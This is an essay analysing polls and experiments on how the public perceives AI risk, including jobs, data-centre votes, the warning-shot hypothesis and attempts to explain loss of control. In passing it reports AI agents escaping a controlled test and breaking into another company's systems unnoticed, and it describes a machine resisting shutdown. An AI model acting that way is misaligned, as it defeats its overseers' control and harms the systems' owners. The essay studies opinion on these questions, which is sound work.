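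Wider use of AI has evidently not reassured Americans overall about jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On a similar question without a time limit, Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

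Fewer people worry about their own jobs, although this worry has also begun to rise. Quinnipiac found that 24% of employed Americans were concerned in 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. The latest rise is larger than sampling error would explain. YouGov found that about 35% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours in both July 2023 and June 2025. The share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Together, the polls suggest that worry about one's own job started to rise only after the middle of 2025.

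In Britain, King's College London found that 69% of workers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, while 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. So in both countries, threats to people's own jobs can explain only part of their worry about employment.

### Why are young adults increasingly worried?

Pew's overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023, but the age groups have changed a great deal:

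| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least concerned group, but the share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026. The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

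*People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young Americans used AI more than any other age group and were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. Because the survey finding compares age groups, it does not show that the individuals who use AI most also dislike it most, as the headline claims, or that using AI made young people dislike it. The young people who dislike AI may not be the ones who use it most.

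Annenberg's figures show how this could happen. About 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, and 47% of the age group expected AI to harm the country. Annenberg did not publish how heavy users and other young people differed, but a hypothetical split of 35% and 54% expecting harm would produce the same 47% total. Young people would then be the most negative age group, even though the heaviest users among them were the least negative. Annenberg also found that heavy use was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 46%, so whether young adults "use AI most" depends on how a survey measures use.

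Many young people have a more obvious reason to worry, because they are about to look for their first serious job. King's College London found that 60% of British university students expect AI to have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduate. Students use AI more than workers do, and they are more likely than the public to see both benefit and danger in it. While 43% of students consider AI positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, 34% expect it to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public.

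### A stake that people could vote on

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, have given some people a more immediate reason to act. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that Americans voted on 41 local data-centre measures on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments.

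The results are a little less sweeping than 40 out of 41 sounds, because nine of the measures were non-binding, about half of the 41 were in Ohio, and measures tend to reach the ballot in places that already have a dispute. Still, opposition is common across the country. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March.

The main reasons for opposing data centres were local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March 2026 about three possible reasons, 72% chose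 electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll didn't offer fear of AI itself as a reason, so it can't show how many people opposed data centres because of it.

Annenberg's results suggest that fear of AI was not the main cause of opposition to data centres. That opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. Non-users and heavy users of AI were almost equally opposed to local data centres (64% and 60%), even though they disagreed sharply about AI's overall effect.

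The votes do show that people will act on a cost of AI when they can picture it and have an easy way to prevent it. Many of these voters were voting on buildings that did not exist yet, so they acted without first-hand experience of the harm. They knew what a higher electricity bill would mean, and the ballot gave them a simple way to act on it, much as the order form did for homeowners who had already decided to test for radon.

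None of this shows that these voters would support limits on how capable AI becomes, or that they understand how people might lose control of it. A voter who opposed a local data centre because of her electricity bill might not object to the same computers two states away. Enough local bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but a single ban may only move a data centre to another town.

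## Do incidents, warnings and news coverage change minds?

Voters opposed data centres partly because they could picture a higher electricity bill. Loss of control over AI is harder to picture, so some people who work on AI risk expect the public to ignore it until something goes visibly wrong. This is the strong form of the warning-shot hypothesis. The weaker form is that a visible incident would help people take AI risk seriously.

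If the strong form is right, worry should stay low before any incident, however many experts warn of harm. After an incident, worry should rise quickly, especially about the kind of harm it revealed. Two episodes allow a rough test. In 2023 the public heard many warnings but saw no accident, and in September 2026 it heard about accidents and warnings together.

### How a signal grows or shrinks on its way to the public

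Hardly anyone witnesses an AI incident. People hear about it from others, who decide what to pass on. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues described this process as the social amplification of risk:

1. Something happens, or someone publishes a warning.
2. Journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends pick it up. Each of them keeps some details, drops others and adds an interpretation.
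3. The public reacts to the version that reaches it. The reaction depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it reminds them of.
4. The reaction has effects of its own, such as boycotts and new laws, and these become news in turn.

A 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how large the later effects can be. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died. About 250 people had measurable contamination, but more than 100,000 came to be checked, and hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from the area. Radon is the opposite case, a deadly hazard that the public underestimates.

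Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazardous events in the United States and found that public reactions followed the number of people exposed more closely than the number hurt or killed. An AI incident that killed no one could therefore still cause alarm if it exposed many people to risk.

The framework is better as a checklist than as a theory, because no result could prove it wrong. If opinion shifts after an incident, researchers can say that someone amplified the signal, and if it doesn't, they can say that someone muffled it. The word "amplification" also implies that the signal had a correct size to begin with. Experts can estimate that size for radon by counting deaths, but nobody can do so for existential risk from AI, so nobody can show that the news exaggerates it or plays it down.

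### The volume and tone of news

The sociologist Allan Mazur argued in the 1980s that the volume of news coverage affects public opinion more than its slant. Opposition to nuclear power and to adding fluoride to drinking water rose when the news covered them more and fell when coverage declined, even when the articles were balanced. Perhaps people who half-follow a dispute between experts remember mainly that the experts disagree. But accidents and protests produce both coverage and opposition, so Mazur's comparison can't show that coverage caused the changes in opposition.

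Experiments avoid this difficulty. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watch the evening news for several days. The researchers had secretly added extra stories about a particular problem, such as weak military defences. Viewers generally came to rate that problem as more important. The exception was inflation, which nearly everyone already thought very important.

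Attention to AI in popular English-language news rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release, according to Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, who analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after. The later articles also linked AI more closely to dangers and quoted experts and political leaders more. Earlier coverage had been largely commercial. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of the AI articles they studied in British outlets were about industry products, initiatives or announcements.

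The New Haven result suggests that years of such coverage would make people think of AI more readily, whether or not it made them more afraid. American polls on extinction roughly match this. Far more people now name AI unprompted, but hardly any more say they are concerned when asked. Even so, the coverage had not made AI a national priority by July 2026.

### 2023: warnings without an accident

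ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The following March, technology leaders signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

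YouGov (2023) has the best figures on how opinion changed, because it had asked Britons the same question since 2016. Respondents chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who chose robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that opinion changed if the difference is too large to be sampling error, as 10 points is. It can't show why opinion changed, because the difference combines the effect of the event with the effects of everything else that happened between the polls and any trend already under way.

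General pessimism and an existing trend both seem weak as explanations for the increase. If Britons had simply become gloomier, other causes of extinction on the list should have gained ground too, but none did. This comparison is slightly unfair because, with only three choices, a vote for AI may mean one fewer for another cause. The earlier trend was small, a rise of only 2 points in six years.

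The trend matters more for a second question. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to draw up realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than the year before and 37 more than in 2016. Support had already grown by 17 points, or about 3 points a year, before ChatGPT existed. Growth at that pace would account for perhaps 4 of the last 20 points.

About one in ten Britons thought human extinction was likely in their lifetime, the same as a year earlier. But AI had moved up the list of possible causes. The share who said the government should plan for it had risen to about the same level as for meteorites (62%) and major earthquakes and volcanic eruptions (64%). More than 80% said the government should plan for each of the nuclear, pandemic and climate threats.

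The event that caused the rise is harder to identify. YouGov's first survey was nine months before ChatGPT's release, and its second was 15 months after the first, around the end of May 2023. The extinction statement therefore had at most a few days to influence respondents, and it may not have appeared yet. In June 2022, between the first survey and ChatGPT's release, a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

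American polls are more useful for judging the statement's effect, because YouGov asked about extinction before and after it. The share of Americans concerned was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April. The statement may have caused a rise that faded within five months, but it did not cause a lasting one. The pause letter could have had more effect, since it came out before the April poll.

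ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed are the most likely main causes of the rise in concern, though these data can't separate their effects. In Pew's polls of Americans, concern had not risen in the first days after ChatGPT's release but jumped over the following months. This delay suggests that merely learning such a machine existed was not enough to cause the jump. It doesn't prove that news coverage was responsible, because millions of people also tried ChatGPT during those months and its effects on schools and offices became clearer.

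This episode is evidence against the strong form of the warning-shot hypothesis, because worry rose even though no AI system had caused a disaster. ChatGPT did make AI's abilities much less abstract, but a successful product launch is not a warning shot in the usual sense. Defending the hypothesis by counting launches would mean that the public gets several warning shots a year and doesn't need to wait for an accident.

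A better defence is that people can worry about a risk without taking it seriously. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 for their first thoughts about AI, far more mentioned everyday matters such as jobs than anything apocalyptic. On this reading, the warnings had made people worry, but only an incident would make them take the risk seriously.

### September 2026: accidents and warnings together

According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test in the summer of 2026 and broken into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first.

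The warnings followed in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax.

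In the terms of the 1988 framework, the industry was amplifying the danger of its own products and the government was attenuating it. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as the makers of CFCs did when they campaigned to discredit the theory of ozone loss. People tend to find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. In an experiment that Elaine Walster and colleagues published in 1966, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones.

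This may be why many Americans believed the leaders of AI companies, even though most people do not trust them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for the news outlet Politico in which about half of respondents thought the leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity meant what they said, while another 26% thought it was marketing. The marketing explanation is plausible, because warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful.

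Other pollsters were at work within days. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) appeared that month. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | Date | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
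| Politico | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain: 17%; significant: 20%; moderate: 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | Negative: 39%; positive: 11% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
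| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very: 38%; somewhat: 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Harm: 53%; good: 34% |
| AP-NORC | Published by 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast: 64%; about right: 27%; too slowly: 8% |

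These levels of concern are high, but that alone does not show that concern has changed. The Politico pollsters asked people to rate a risk, and someone who calls it moderate need not be terrified, so the result does not establish Landymore's claim that most Americans are "now terrified". Even "almost certain" is ambiguous in a question about what AI *could* do, because a person can be almost certain that something is possible and still think it unlikely.

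Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of a September effect for the same reason. Nine months before the warnings, YouGov found about the same level of concern in Britain with a similarly worded question. The comparison is between two countries, but it suggests that a question about what AI could do may draw this much concern even without prominent warnings.

Two of the American questions had been asked before. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters correctly called this a new high, but the series had begun only in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the change is about 4 points and the rise could be chance. August is also an imperfect baseline, since the agents had escaped during the summer and some people may already have heard about such incidents.

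On the other question, Quinnipiac's about daily life, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the two polls were about the same size, a true rise of more than 2 or 3 points is unlikely, even allowing for sampling error.

Polls of this size can miss a modest effect. Reuters reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies calling for slower development. If the news had turned one in twenty of those people against AI, the share of Americans opposed to it would have risen by about 3.5 points, which a single pair of polls could easily miss. But an effect as large as the 23-point fall in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island would have been obvious.

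The daily-life question also does a poor job of measuring fear of losing control of AI. Someone who hears that an AI agent broke into a company's computers may well worry more about where AI is heading, but she has no reason to expect more trouble from the app that plans her bus route. She would give Quinnipiac the same answer as if she had ignored the news. The lack of change in the poll is good evidence that the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, but weak evidence about whether they changed anyone's view of existential risk.

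Ideally, someone would have asked about extinction in August and again in late September. YouGov asked about it that September but compared the answers with those from 2023, so the increase among liberals could have come at any time in those three years. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same warnings, and it would also need a poll from just before them to show that they caused the increase in worry.

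#### Did people want more done?

If the incidents made people take AI risk more seriously, support for restraint should have grown. It was high in September. According to Reuters, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted American companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

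Yet support for restraint was also high in April 2023, when more than 60% of Americans backed a six-month pause in both of YouGov's polls. The questions have been worded too differently over time to say that support has fallen, but the 2023 polls show that most Americans would endorse a pause even before any AI agent had escaped. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, because none of these questions made them choose between AI safety and other priorities, such as lower rents.

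Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for the AP-NORC poll, told reporters that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. This is only one man's answer, but it suggests that people can hear new warnings and still picture the danger as they did before.

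### Did the change last?

By October the news had moved on to the midterm elections, though AI was an issue in them. In a poll of 9–13 October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found 57% calling AI a bad thing for society. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That was the lowest figure for any danger on the list:

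| Possible result of AI's growth | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

The warning-shot hypothesis predicts that people will worry most about the harm they have just seen. Hacking was the top worry, which fits the hypothesis because the escaped agents had hacked. But Americans also ranked cyber attacks near the top of a list of global risks in the survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019, so hacking might have come first even without the incident.

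*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a larger Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted on 12–18 October. More Americans than before were worried that AI was moving too fast, which fits the calls for a slowdown. However, Pew also found sharp rises, driven by young adults, in the share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools. Escaped agents have no obvious connection to either of these concerns. Arguments over data centres and homework done by chatbots are more plausible causes, and both began long before September.

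Worry about jobs had also been growing. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that by early June, 53% of Americans were worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk.

The latest figures come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 9 December. *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru, reports that 52% of Americans agreed that AI was bad for humanity, up from 47% in August. *ΗΠΑ* (2026), on the Greek site Newpost.gr, dates the earlier figure to August 2025, but the Lenta.ru article also compares the parties' views with those of "four months earlier", so August 2026 is probably right.

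The 5-point rise is slightly more than sampling error would explain if both polls had margins of about 3 points, and it is the best sign that opinion had not returned to its level before the warnings. But Democrats went from 49% to 60%, while Republicans barely changed, going from 49% to 47%. If an incident had made the public as a whole more aware of the risk, both parties should have moved, so the election campaign is a strong competing explanation for the rise.

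A second competing cause is a series of technical failures shortly before the December poll. They knocked out email services and stopped flights across the United States for hours. Newpost.gr reports that 58% of Americans thought AI had probably played a part. Many security experts thought it had done so indirectly, blaming the failures on organisations rushing to repair software flaws that AI had recently helped to find.

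If Renn and colleagues are right that exposure matters more than casualties, these failures should have made a deeper impression than the escaped agents, because far more people experienced them. But a passenger whose flight is cancelled won't know that AI was involved unless someone tells her. Similarly, a storm can change people's views on climate change only if they connect the two. People who already disliked AI were probably quicker to connect it with the failures, so some of the 58% may be a result of worry about AI rather than a cause of it.

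Incidents may have contributed to a small rise in worry in the autumn of 2026, which is consistent with the weaker form of the warning-shot hypothesis. But they coincided with expert warnings, an election campaign and the technical failures, and no available poll can separate the effects. The strong form would require a clear jump in worry after the incidents, and there wasn't one. Its supporters can still argue that the incidents were too small, since they killed nobody and happened out of sight inside computers. That may be true, but unless supporters say beforehand how large an incident has to be, no amount of public indifference could count against the hypothesis. It is also too soon to know whether the December figure will last, as American support for nuclear energy had returned to its previous level a year after Fukushima.

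## Can explanation make AI risk clearer?

News of an AI incident rarely explains how people could lose control of AI altogether. Researchers have tested several talks, articles and public forums meant to explain this, but most of the tests measured whether people changed their opinions, not whether they understood the danger better.

Suppose Denise hears a Nobel laureate say on the radio that AI could wipe out humanity. She raises her estimate of the risk from 3% to 30%, but still thinks the danger is that the army's robots will start to hate people. The laureate has persuaded her without explaining anything. Now suppose that, instead of hearing the laureate, she hears a colleague explain why a machine might resist being shut down without hating anyone. She can repeat the argument accurately, but she thinks engineers would spot the problem in time, so she lowers her estimate to 1%. A pollster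 who asked only for her estimate would conclude that only the laureate had improved her understanding.

This kind of persuasion is legitimate, since few people can check the technical arguments themselves. Trusting a well-informed person may give Denise a better estimate than reasoning from an incomplete explanation. But if laureates disagree, or she has to choose between a ban on army robots and safety tests for chatbots, she needs to know how the harm would happen.

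### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from the harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 Americans and Britons recruited through Prolific.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how significant their impact would be if they occurred. The table shows how far the catastrophe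 headlines moved the average rating.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale; +0.31 on a 1–10 scale |
| Capability of causing immediate harms | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale; +0.14 on a 1–10 scale |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale |
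| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look like successes by chance. After adjustment for this, three results in the table remain clear. In both February and June, catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In February they also made it seem more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the 0.42 drop in May suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June sample.

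So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about biased decisions or lost jobs, at least in the minutes afterwards. It could still distract newspapers and parliaments from those problems, because they have limited space and time, while survey respondents can give every risk a 10.

In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying people are "much more worried about present risks", but the questions measured likelihood and impact, and people can worry more about the less likely of two harms. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The scale may explain part of this, since it stops at 10 and leaves little room to rate anything much higher than a serious harm. But the Germans who rated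 AI destroying humanity also gave oddly mild answers. Five headlines are probably too few to make anyone picture extinction, let alone work out how it would happen.

Longer texts seem to have a stronger effect on people's general opinion of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They kept the 97 who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, these participants saw AI's effect on society as less positive, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and the later questions may have invited more negative answers. The questions about loss of control also changed,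 and those results were inconclusive.

The main part of the study tested whether describing AI in human terms misleads people. Some of the other 718 participants read, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made almost no difference to their views on control, jobs, responsibility or safety. If people do picture AI as a kind of person, changing the verbs in a few articles won't quickly change that.

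### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

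Respondents estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

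| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of at least 29 raising it would have been about 1 in 17,000. The downward shift among self-described experts, however, comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. That is possible, but two people are too few to show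 it.

The reason so many others moved up is less clear. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same audience would have answered after an hour with a speaker who thinks the danger is small. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the man they had just applauded, though the survey was anonymous, which reduces that concern. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reported that telling people what researchers hoped to find hardly changed the results of online survey experiments. But their participants were at computers, not in a hall with the speaker.

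The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The result is therefore a poor guide to how the talk would affect a random sample of Americans, although this self-selection doesn't explain why estimates rose during the evening. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been the ones who liked the talk least.

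The evidence that newcomers were easier to persuade has another weakness, because the researchers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard before it. Someone impressed by the talk might have realised how little she had known and called herself a newcomer. That alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

Nobody asked the audience to explain the argument, but people became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, and take this as a sign that those people had updated their beliefs. An eloquent speaker could produce the same pattern without teaching anyone much, since people often overrate their understanding until they have to explain something themselves.

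### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Before and after reading a single argument, each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment. Because the arguments were written, a speaker's charm could not affect the estimates. The ten real arguments, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, include a version of the familiar one about highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

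In the main poll of 500 people, the arguments raised estimates by an average of only 1.3 points. Of the participants, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, a much more even split than at Harvard. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggests adding a reply to each counterargument, which would test whether people weighed the objections or merely noticed that some existed.

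The eleventh argument was a decoy. Participants read that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which the heading presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. On average, they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Perhaps they were judging whether the statement was true, and it was a good prediction about music. A high rating for "compelling" therefore doesn't show that someone has followed an argument from its premises to its conclusion.

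The decoy did worse at raising estimates, ranking third from last. The argument from expert opinion came last. It told people that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but the average participant had started at 24%, so the figure may well have pulled estimates down, as the same commenter suspects. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. That fits the common preference for human culprits, but only about 45 people read each argument, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

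### Weekends of discussion

Deliberative polls give people much more time, and some test knowledge separately from opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers survey a representative sample and give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts before answering a second survey.

The largest example here took place over a weekend in October 2023, when Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report participants' answers before and after:

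| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew how chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| Knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| Knew what data language models learn from | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 77.6% → 81.7% | 56.4% → 61.0% | 65.8% → 74.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% |

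Participants learned something, but less than one might hope. The briefing materials contained every answer, but after a weekend of discussion more than 60% of the Americans still could not pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work. Participants improved most on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make confidently. The definition of a word is easier to remember than a description of a process, so the argument for existential risk, which also describes a process, may be hard to remember too.

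People became more positive about AI as they learned about everyday chatbots, which seems to support the fiction view that accurate knowledge calms people down. But that knowledge doesn't bear on whether people could switch off a far more capable system. In Brazil, views of AI improved even though fewer people knew how chatbots work. The share of Americans who had used a chatbot also rose by about 12 points, and using one can itself make AI seem safer. Learning about a flaw did not turn people against AI in Spain and the United States, where general views of AI improved while agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their data rose by more than 11 points.

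The forum's participants were also unusually willing to take part. Only about 9% of the people first interviewed did, so Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to whole national populations seems too strong.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. At Harvard, newcomers also moved the most, but towards alarm. People who know little about AI apparently move in whichever direction the event leans. Persuasion would produce this pattern, but so would learning if each event taught a different part of the truth.

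Other forums have had similar results. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) used a control group and found that people became more supportive of AI in government decisions after learning about its use in refugee placement, job support for welfare claimants, and parole. In *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 503 Americans and Indians who discussed AI agents in November 2025 were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. That safeguard assumes the agent will wait for approval, which the argument about loss of control calls into question.

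The topics of these forums limit what they can show about existential risk. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* likewise concerned algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. A forum on loss of control could use the same format and test participants' knowledge of each step of the argument, using questions approved by people on both sides.

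### Jobs and children instead of extinction?

Campaigners who find extinction hard to explain could talk about something else, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend on the basis of a message test run on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test covered six themes, with three messages on each. The 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, behind jobs and children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it came last in every group.

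Trippenbach and his colleagues work in advocacy and related policy roles, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They want governments to prevent catastrophes, so they had no obvious reason to hope that the extinction message would fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend to other campaigners.

In a forced choice like this, one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Messages that match what people already think also do better in this kind of test. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and limited knowledge of AI. A message about jobs therefore has a sympathetic audience, but it may not change many minds.

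An experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that expert forecasts do little to change people's views on AI and jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that they told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. The forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would come or their views on what the government should do. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing work, perhaps because people found it more believable. Participants may simply not have believed the date they were given. Exponential growth bias can't explain the weak response, because they didn't have to calculate anything.

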